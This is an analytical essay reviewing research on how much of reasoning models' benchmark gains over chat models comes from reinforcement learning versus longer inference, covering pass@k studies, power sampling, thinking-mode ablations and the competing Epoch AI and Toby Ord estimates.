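If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach, the base model should catch up given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by sampling models before and after reinforcement learning up to 1,024 times per problem. They scored the models with the standard pass@k estimator. For each chart, they drew as many samples per problem as the largest k, so at that k a problem counts as solved if one sample is correct. If only one of 1,024 samples is correct, the estimate for that problem is k/1,024, which is about 0.001 at k = 1, 0.25 at k = 256 and 1 at k = 1,024.

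The trained models did better with few samples per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

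Longer training widened the gap at large k. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The crossover is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH-500 the models trained with all six still scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The evidence that the gap narrows is stronger, since the trained models led by around 40 points at k = 1.

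#### Lucky guesses, bad reasoning and short training

A model can be right by luck when it gets so many tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

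A stricter measure would count a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. This could move the crossover to a larger k, or remove it, if the base model reaches correct answers through bad reasoning more often than the other model does. The manual checks can't show whether it does, because they cover about thirty problems per model and record whether any sound chain exists, not how many of the correct samples were sound.

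The other main objection is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, treat the question as unsettled and cite *ProRL*, a paper on prolonged training, for the view that it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training with a curriculum. The falling scores in the table suggest that extending the same run would not be enough.

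Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outputs. It scored higher than its base model at every k, so there was no crossover. If OpenAI trained o1 on similar outputs before or during its reinforcement learning, the crossover may not apply to o1.

#### Equal tokens instead of equal tries

Yue and colleagues gave both models the same number of samples, which is not the same amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and published average lengths for 120 AIME problems: 3,248 tokens for the base model and 6,504 for the trained one. The trained model therefore gets half as many samples for the same tokens:

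| Tokens per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| About 416,000 | 52.5% (128 samples) | 51.9% (64 samples) |
| About 832,000 | 61.6% (256 samples) | 57.1% (128 samples) |

The base model needed 256 samples to match the other model when both were given the same number of samples, but it had caught up by 128 samples when both were given the same number of tokens.

All of these scores assume a perfect checker. Without one, the trained model looks much better. A single sample from it scored 19.3%, while a vote among 16 base-model samples scored 16.7% and used about eight times as many tokens. The difference is only about three problems. The comparison can therefore support attributing most of the gain to compute if someone can check the answers, but to the better model if nobody can.

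### Better sampling from the base model

Repeated sampling is a crude way to use compute on a base model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used a more careful method, power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, which makes the most likely answers much more likely.

Lowering the temperature, a common setting, does the same thing one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with 40% probability, and another leads to three different solutions with 20% probability each. Lowering the temperature compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, and picks the first opening 16% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 3 × 0.2⁴, and picks it 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to one likely solution over those that lead to several less likely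 ones.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and randomly keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the more likely one. It repeats this ten times before the next block.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

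| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched the trained model on maths and science and beat it on programming. But most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. On MATH-500, this closed 19 points of the 29-point gap between the base model and the trained one, and power sampling added about 6 more.

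Gaining those 6 points took 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, with answers averaging 679 tokens. The multiplier is 10 × length / (4 × 192), so it grows with the length of the answer and would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reduces the number of tokens by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

The trained models in this comparison were also poor proxies for o1. The Qwen model averaged 671 tokens per answer, compared with 600 for the base model, so it had not learned to reason at length. Reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's largest win was over a model that training had made worse at the task.

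Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Across three models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sampling like this seems to replace training on problems the base model can nearly solve, but not on the kind where o1 gained most.

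### Switching the thinking off

Ma and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with and without its thinking phase, keeping the weights fixed and changing only the reasoning. The model did better without thinking at about 700 tokens, but at around 3,500 tokens it did better with thinking when only single samples were compared.

Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture. Comparing it to the reasoning model with thinking switched off gives a rough idea of what the training changed apart from the thinking phase. Testing the reasoning model alone would show only what that phase adds.

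That second gap was large on several tests. On MiniF2F and ProofNet, which require formal proofs that a computer can check, the reasoning model clearly beat the chat model with or without thinking. It did about as well without thinking, using less than a third of the tokens, so thinking added almost nothing to its gain over the chat model. On both years of AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the reasoning model also beat the chat model in both modes, but thinking helped on single samples. On AMC 2023 and the olympiad problems, the chat model caught up when it had enough samples.

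The model still reasons when the thinking phase is switched off, because it writes a worked solution in its answer. On LiveCodeBench, the answers were hardly any shorter. Some of what looks like a pure training effect may therefore be reasoning that has moved from the thinking phase into the answer.

#### What cutting off a chain does to the score

The 700-token result needs more caution because when the model reached its limit while still thinking, Ma and colleagues ended the thinking and made it give a final answer at once. The model may therefore have spent its 700 tokens exploring and then had to guess, whereas in no-thinking mode it spent them on a solution. This fits the results on AMC 2023, where the thinking mode's answers were more scattered than the no-thinking mode's at 700 tokens and about equally scattered at 1,700.

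*The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how much of such a gap can come from truncation. It tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking on and off under the same token limits. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it, but 98.6% of the thinking responses had hit the limit. The few that finished were all correct. Thinking caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 without thinking.

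Low-limit tests like these are good evidence that long reasoning wastes tokens on easy questions. But we can infer little from them about how well the trained model could reason in 700 tokens, because it wasn't trained to finish within that limit. If OpenAI's models behave the same way, limiting o1 to the few hundred tokens GPT-4o uses would understate how much training improved it.

### Apple's equal-token comparison

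Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, avoided this problem by giving the non-thinking model more samples instead of cutting off the thinking model's reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They plotted pass@k against total tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the thinking and non-thinking versions scored about the same on MATH-500. The thinking versions scored higher on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. The newer problems might need more reasoning, or the older ones might have leaked into the training data and helped the non-thinking versions. The researchers could not tell which, but they noted that people did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which counts against the idea that the 2025 contest was harder.

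"The Illusion of Thinking" compared thinking and non-thinking models on four puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking ones on small puzzles, the thinking models led on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest. A simulator checked every move. Pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of k attempts is correct, is a fairer measure here than on a maths contest because a user with the same simulator could pick out the correct attempt.

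Most criticism of the paper concerns the scores of zero. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, or fewer than two per move, which is too few to write out the solution. Another puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, and the paper used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. That boat makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. A zero on either puzzle at these sizes does not measure reasoning.

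Lack of space can't explain all of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found. The models began to write shorter chains of thought as puzzles approached the point of failure, while still well below their output limit. The criticism also doesn't affect the results on small and medium puzzles, which are the ones relevant to o1.

### One long chain or many short ones

Reasoning models learn, among other things, to build on their earlier work instead of starting again. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested how much this helps without further training. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts were either independent or sequential, with the model seeing its previous attempts and trying to improve on them. Sequential attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME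 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

That gap is mostly an effect of the token limit. At 4,096 tokens per attempt, many of the independent attempts probably stopped before reaching an answer, while the linked ones could continue in the next round. According to *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the same model scores 70.3% on AIME 2025 under ordinary conditions. The linked attempts scored about 6 points higher than that, or two problems. On GPQA Diamond, where answers are shorter, linking six attempts added 3 points or less for four of the five models.

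In Mirzaei's tests, by contrast, voting beat criticising and rewriting when both used the same number of tokens. The model usually finished within its token limit, so it had less to gain from a second round, and with only 1.5 billion parameters it was probably worse at finding its own mistakes.

*When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) used MMMU, a broad exam, to compare thinking and instruct (chat) versions of models that can read images. The thinking versions scored higher with any number of samples from one to ten, even when both versions had the same limit of 16,384 tokens. But extra samples could replace some of the thinking, especially in smaller models, and most of that benefit came from the first six to eight samples. In subjects that depend on recognition, such as art and history, the larger instruct models often matched or beat the thinking versions.

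#### A chat model with the larger budget

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest open equivalent of giving GPT-4o as much time as o1, using the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct version almost always stops within 16,000 tokens, so they had it reason, summarise its work in a paragraph or two, discard the rest, and reason again from the summary. It had 12 to 16 rounds and a total limit of 192,000 to 256,000 tokens. The thinking version had a single chain of reasoning of up to 81,000 tokens.

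| Test | Instruct, one round | Instruct, many rounds | Thinking | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.0% | 59.4% | 81.3% | 38% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 39.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 74% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 40.9% | 46.3% | 53.8% | 42% |
| FrontierScience | 23.3% | 29.5% | 25.7% | all of it |

HMMT is the Harvard-MIT maths tournament, and the last two rows cover olympiad-level maths and science problems. On the three maths tests, more than doubling the token limit closed between two-fifths and three-quarters of the gap. The AIME row may overstate what training added, because its problems are the most likely of the four sets to have leaked into the training data.

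These shares are probably higher than GPT-4o's would be. Qwen's instruct model already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning on hard problems, while GPT-4o usually stops after a few hundred, so the two Qwen models are much closer in reasoning length to begin with.

Wu, Qu and colleagues then trained the instruct model to reason from its own summaries. With 16,000 tokens, the trained model scored about 40% on HMMT, almost the same as before training. With 192,000 tokens, it scored 66.3%, compared with 56.7% for the original model using the same method and budget. The measured improvement from training therefore depended on the token budget.

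They also collected problems that the instruct model had failed 256 times in a row. Working in rounds with a limit of 256,000 tokens, the untrained model solved 20% of them in at least one of 16 tries, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Choosing problems that repeated sampling had failed to solve biases the comparison towards longer reasoning. Even so, the result shows that longer reasoning can solve some problems that hundreds of separate samples miss, and that training can increase the number solved. It is also some evidence against reading Yue and colleagues' crossover as a fixed limit.

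### Do trained models reason differently, or only for longer?

Training appears to have changed more than how much the thinking version of the large Qwen3 model writes. Extra length alone should not lower its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, but it scored 47.0% there, while the instruct version scored 54.3%. On AIME, the thinking version scored higher.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) tested OLMo and Qwen models on arguments such as this one: 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. Most people would reject this argument, but it is valid in formal logic, and the thinking models nearly always accepted it. On arguments where logic and common sense disagree, instruct models with chain-of-thought prompting often came closer to everyday judgement. The budgets were not equal, but longer reasoning alone is unlikely to make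 a model prefer textbook logic. Training on problems with formal answers is a more likely cause.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models, including matched thinking and instruct versions. Thinking models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. Longer responses leave more room for corrections, so length could account for some or all of this difference.

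Nyandwi and colleagues compared several answers by the same model to the same MATH-500 question. Answers with a self-correction were 27 percentage points more likely to be right for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, and 8 points more likely for the instruct version. Thinking models also reached the right answer after a flawed step 41% of the time on MATH-500, against 18% for instruct models, but instruct models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. These results are correlations, and GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling, which may have affected which steps it labelled as flawed.

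Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared the internal activity of reasoning models and their chat counterparts. As a model writes, the list of numbers that makes up its internal state changes with each token, tracing a path. They divided the straight-line distance from start to finish by the length of the path, removed the part that response length predicts, and checked whether the rest varied with the difficulty of the problem. In programming, the median correlation with difficulty was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the chat models. The gap was smaller in maths (0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent on logic puzzles (0.26 and 0.24). The reasoning models therefore differed in more than response length, but the difference was clear only in programming. Unlike o1, five of the six reasoning models had learned from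 another model's outputs and not from reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a causal test. They had the Qwen3-4B base model write each AIME answer, but inserted the next token preferred by the version trained with reinforcement learning whenever the two models' most likely tokens differed. They made this substitution at about 4% of positions. The score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

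Those few choices mattered for their content as well as for the length they added. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary words, and choosing them required running the trained model at every step. In this experiment, the same few decisions made the reasoning both longer and better, so removing the extra length would also have removed part of what the model had learned.

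## Dividing the chat-to-reasoning gain between training and longer reasoning

Two published estimates use the same data but divide the gain from turning a chat model into a reasoning model differently. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI credited about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning. Toby Ord credited between 63% and 92% to longer reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about how to separate the two effects, because reasoning training itself makes a model write more.

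### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ho and Berg, writing in August 2025, first asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The answer is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
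2. Fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to them, which gives an expected score for each amount of training compute.
3. Find the reasoning model's score on that curve and read off the training compute that goes with it.
4. Divide by the compute that went into the chat model.

A model trained in the old way would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond.

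The slope of the curve matters a great deal here. On the simplest S-curve, the log-odds of the score rise by a fixed amount, b, for every tenfold increase in training compute. If the chat model lies on the curve, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^((log-odds of the reasoning model's score − log-odds of the chat model's score) / b)

OpenAI's launch scores of 50.6% and 77.3% are 1.20 apart in log-odds. With a slope of 1.26, that difference implies a ninefold gain, but a slope of 1 would imply a 16-fold gain and a slope of 2 a fourfold gain. These slopes are only illustrations, since Ho and Berg used scores from Epoch's own benchmarking, but the slope of a curve fitted to a handful of models could easily be off by this much.

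Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all of their improvement to compute. That can make the curve too steep, and a steeper curve gives a smaller gain. One of Ho and Berg's main caveats is therefore that they might be underestimating the effect of reasoning.

They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that set, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the contest. They paired GPT-4o with o1-preview, with o1 at medium and high effort, and with o3 at high effort. The o3 pair was the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 from the later GPT-4.1. Across these pairs and similar pairs of Anthropic models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

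A tenfold gain looks large next to the small increase in training compute. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their chat counterparts. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), put the increase for the first reasoning models at roughly 1%.

But the compute-equivalent gain leaves out inference compute. It starts from o1's full score, including what its long chain of thought contributed, and converts the whole improvement into training compute. The ninefold figure therefore combines the gains from better training and longer reasoning. Dividing it between them would require a third measurement, such as the trained model's score with its long reasoning switched off.

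### The split from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made that third measurement possible. It can answer with or without extended thinking, using the same weights, and developers can limit how many tokens it uses to think. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If so, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off would measure the effect of the training, and the further gain from turning thinking on would measure the effect of longer reasoning.

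Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so Ho and Berg divided the gain with thinking on by the gain with thinking off to find the contribution of longer reasoning. An even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from training and another 3.2 from longer reasoning. Their results for three thinking budgets showed a roughly even split.

As Ho and Berg pointed out, some of the gain in the first step, the "training" half, came from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. They also noted that larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains, so the split depends on the budget. It also varies by subject. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

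The assumption about the base model is plausible but hard to check. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) calls the standard mode "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" without describing the upgrade. The price per token stayed the same, which is consistent with a model of the same size but doesn't prove it. Anthropic also said it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for maths and programming competitions and more for business tasks. OpenAI may have made a different choice, so the split for Claude could understate how much training improved o1's score on a test like AIME.

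Ho and Berg couldn't find a cleaner pair in the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families because they had too few data points to fit a curve for any of them. DeepSeek's chat model, V3, had also learned some reasoning from an earlier version of R1, which makes the gap between V3 and R1 look smaller. This weakens Apple's equal-token comparison of the two as well.

### Ord's comparison at equal length

Two months later, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same Epoch data and the same assumption about the base model. Ord plotted each model's score against its average number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its different settings lay close to a straight line, which he extended back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the improvement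 from training at equal length. The rest of the improvement, from that point on the line up to the best score, comes from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer reasoning | Total gain | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

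The longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on MATH, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA. Longer reasoning accounted for the smallest share of the gain on GPQA, perhaps because many of its questions depend on factual recall.

Much of the difference between Ord's split and Ho and Berg's even one comes from how they treat the two- to threefold increase in tokens with thinking off. Ord's MATH line rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much would add 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points from training, the model with thinking off should score 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 34% to 44% of the total gain. Ho and Berg counted that whole step as training and got about half. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from measuring in compute-equivalent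 gain instead of percentage points.

Ord's boundary is better for a comparison at equal budgets, because a token costs the same whether the model writes it while thinking or in its answer. But his method has to extrapolate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at equal length from a few points, since its shortest answers in Epoch's runs were already two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

#### Straight lines near 0% and 100%

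The shape of the line affects the extrapolation, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Here are two invented models whose scores at four evenly spaced lengths (on a logarithmic scale) lie on an S-curve. The last two columns estimate the score one step shorter than the shortest test:

| Scores at the four lengths | S-curve | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% | 27% | 39% |
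| 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% | 2% | −14% |

Scores level off as they approach 100%, which flattens the straight line fitted to them. Extending that line back to short reasoning lengths then overestimates the trained model's score, by 12 points in this example, and so overstates the gain from training. Near 0%, this method underestimates the score and understates the gain from training.

Ord thought the straight-line fit partly explained the extreme 92% share on the mock AIME. He also tried S-curves and reported that with every one, training still contributed substantially less than longer reasoning, so the ordering is more certain than the exact shares.

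### Two ways to divide one gain

Ord first calculates the gain from training the chat model, then the gain from letting the trained model write for longer. One could equally well give the chat model more inference compute first and train it afterwards. For o1 on AIME, the two orders give nearly opposite answers about how much each step contributed.

Call the base model b, the trained model r, the small budget c and the large budget C. A launch chart shows the gain

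S_r(C) − S_b(c)

where S is the score. Both the model and the budget have changed, so dividing the gain takes two more scores: the trained model at the small budget, and the base model at the large one.

| AIME 2024 | Small budget (c) | Large budget (C) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (b) | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1 (r) | about 20% | 74.4% |

Three of these figures come from OpenAI's launch table. GPT-4o's score at the large budget comes from a vote among 64 answers, which together probably used at least about as many tokens as one o1 answer.

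The 20% is a rough reading of a chart, not a published score. Ord judged that o1's accuracy in OpenAI's unlabelled test-time chart rises from roughly 20% to 80% as compute increases 100-fold, and the 20% stands in for o1 at GPT-4o's budget. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI repeated the reading but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few data points. The left end of the chart may not match the length of GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI also did not explain how it restricted o1's reasoning, and cutting chains of thought off midway would have lowered the score.

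With those four scores, the gain can be divided in either order:

- Train first, then add compute: [S_r(c) − S_b(c)] + [S_r(C) − S_r(c)]
- Add compute first, then train: [S_b(C) − S_b(c)] + [S_r(C) − S_b(C)]

| Order | Points credited to training | Points credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train first | about 11 (16%) | about 54 (84%) |
| Compute first | 61 (94%) | 4 (6%) |

Both rows add up to the same 65 points. They differ because most of the gain needs the training and the extra compute together. Training alone, at the small budget, adds about 11 points. Compute alone, with GPT-4o's weights, adds 4. The remaining 50 or so appear only when a trained model gets a large budget. Statisticians call this an interaction:

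interaction = S_r(C) − S_r(c) − S_b(C) + S_b(c) ≈ 74.4 − 20 − 13.4 + 9.3 ≈ 50

Whichever change comes second gets credit for all 50 points. If the model is trained first, the gain appears when compute is added, so it is attributed to compute. In the reverse order it is attributed to training, because GPT-4o could hardly use the extra compute without the training.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a base model scores 10% at either budget, and the trained model scores 10% at the small budget and 70% at the large one. Neither training nor the larger budget raises the score by itself, so a correct calculation credits the whole 60-point gain to whichever is counted second.

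#### How much the rough reading matters

If o1's score at the small budget is wrong, the train-first shares change but the compute-first shares stay the same:

| o1's score at the small budget | Share credited to compute, train first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 40% | 53% |

In this order, training would be the larger part only if o1 scored above about 42% with GPT-4o's budget. That is possible, but it is twice the score that Ord read off the chart. In the compute-first order, compute would be the larger part only if GPT-4o reached about 42% with the large budget. Voting raised its score to 13.4%, though better ways to use the compute might raise it further.

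Measuring in log-odds instead of points makes the results less lopsided but doesn't reverse them. Compute accounts for 73% of the gain if training is counted first and 12% if compute is counted first. The interaction falls from 77% of the total in points to 61% in log-odds.

Splitting the interaction equally, which is the same as averaging the two orders, would give training 55% of the points and compute 45%. The equal split is only a convention, so I'd be suspicious of anyone who quoted these shares as a measurement.

 

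#### What question each order answers

The train-first order suits someone who already has o1 and wants to know how much its long reasoning adds. If o1 had to answer as briefly as GPT-4o, it would lose about 54 points of its 65-point lead. Ord's choice of this order makes sense because his main concern was running costs, for which this is the relevant figure.

Measuring the gain from compute before the gain from training suits someone who has only GPT-4o and a large budget. Voting closes only about 6% of the gap, so they would still need the training. That 6% is the relevant figure for judging whether o1 was GPT-4o with more time to work.

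Ord's shares for Claude therefore don't imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 28 points on MATH from 30 times as many tokens. His data don't include a run of the older model at that budget, so the compute-first split and the interaction are unknown. Ord didn't claim otherwise. He said the training taught the model to use longer chains productively, and he counted the benefit of those chains under inference.

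On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI published a majority-vote score for GPT-4o but no low-budget score for o1, so the gain can be divided only in the compute-first order.

The interaction is sometimes smaller. When Wu, Qu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B reason in rounds on the Harvard-MIT maths tournament, the larger budget raised its score from 39.8% to 56.7% before the extra training, and from about 40% to 66.3% after it. Compute accounts for about 99% of the total gain of 26.5 points if training is counted first, and for 64% if compute is counted first. It accounts for most of the gain in either order because the original model could already use a larger budget well. The order matters much more for o1 because GPT-4o could not use a larger budget well.

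### Objections to Ord's shares

Public pairs of models differ in more than their reasoning training. Anthropic may have changed the pre-training data, the chat training or anything else between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Ord anticipated this objection and argued that such changes would only strengthen his conclusion. If they raised the newer model's score at equal length, reasoning training contributed even less than the 4 to 9 points he attributed to it.

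That reply works if the other changes raised the line by the same amount at every length, but they could also have made it steeper. A model that knows more mathematics may gain more from each extra thousand tokens. Some of the 28 points on MATH would then have come from a better base model rather than from longer reasoning, so the direction of the error is less certain than Ord suggested.

A better test would fix the base model, vary the amount of reinforcement learning, and run every version at the same set of token budgets. Ord said that people inside the leading companies could do this easily, but that it would be hard for anyone else. He listed other companies' models and later generations of reasoning models as further work, so his estimated shares apply to one early pair of models on three benchmarks. His later estimates of how reinforcement learning scales use different evidence.

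Developers can also use extra inference to train the next model, by having a current model reason at length and keeping the chains that reach correct answers as training data. The next model may then get the same answers with fewer tokens. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Epoch also says that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

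If longer reasoning accounts for 82% of a gain in one generation of models, the next generation may achieve the same gain with much less reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat Ord's percentages as constants. It doesn't change the split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1, because those models needed long chains of reasoning to get their scores.

Comparing slopes also makes training and inference look more interchangeable than they are. Voting over GPT-4o's answers on AIME would level off far below 74%, and if the base model's ceiling is below the trained model's score, no amount of inference compute can replace the training. Epoch AI similarly argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of test-time compute, though largely by making longer outputs productive.

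Reasonably good evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Ord's essay. On the three benchmarks he checked, an early reasoning model limited to its predecessor's output length would have lost most of its advantage. Tests of open models at short token limits agree with this. The evidence does not show that the predecessor could have gained the same advantage by writing more.

### Changing only the thinking level

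Newer models with adjustable thinking make one part of this easier to measure. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models from several companies on 820 new problems that need common knowledge but several kinds of reasoning at once. One is a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. The researchers, who work at Meta, kept all the problems private until after the tests, so no model could have trained on them.

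They treated each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker. Each got an ability score, θ, from a statistical model in which

log-odds of the score on a problem = a × (θ − b)

plus an adjustment for how strict the grader was. Here b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On a typical problem a is about 1, so raising θ by 1 would lift a score of 50% to 73%.

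| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.53 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.85 | – | +0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | −0.04 | +0.36 | +0.58 | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | – | +0.14 | +0.76 | +1.06 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | +0.60 | +1.05 | +1.21 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | – | – | +1.55 | +1.62 | +1.63 |

Raising effort from low to high added 0.92 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.62 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Gains of this size can reverse a ranking. GPT-5 at high effort scored above the newer Claude 4.6 Opus at low effort, but clearly below it when both ran at high effort. Going from high to extra high added almost nothing for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 Pro.

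Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, comes closest to the chat-to-reasoning comparison because its thinking can be turned off. With thinking off, it scored 0.68 above GPT-4o, and medium thinking added another 1.02. In the train-first order, thinking therefore accounts for 60% of its 1.70 lead over GPT-4o. Gemma is a much later model from another company, so the other 40% includes years of unrelated progress. The budgets also differ in unknown ways.

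The benefit of thinking depended on the kind of problem, much as in Ord's results. Averaged across models, going from low to high added 0.81 on problems labelled temporal reasoning and 0.72 on lateral thinking, but about 0.35 on chemistry and 0.34 on biology.

The scoring may somewhat favor the highest thinking levels. Long chains are more likely to time out or return nothing, which happened on 8% to 13% of attempts in a few configurations with high thinking levels. Patel and colleagues treated these attempts as missing, whereas ARC Prize had counted o3's missing answers as wrong. Because of this choice, GPT-5.4's ability score rose slightly from high to extra high, even though its raw average fell from 0.620 to 0.616. Ignoring server errors is fair, but some of the chains that timed out would probably have ended in a wrong answer, and timing out is itself a drawback of longer reasoning.

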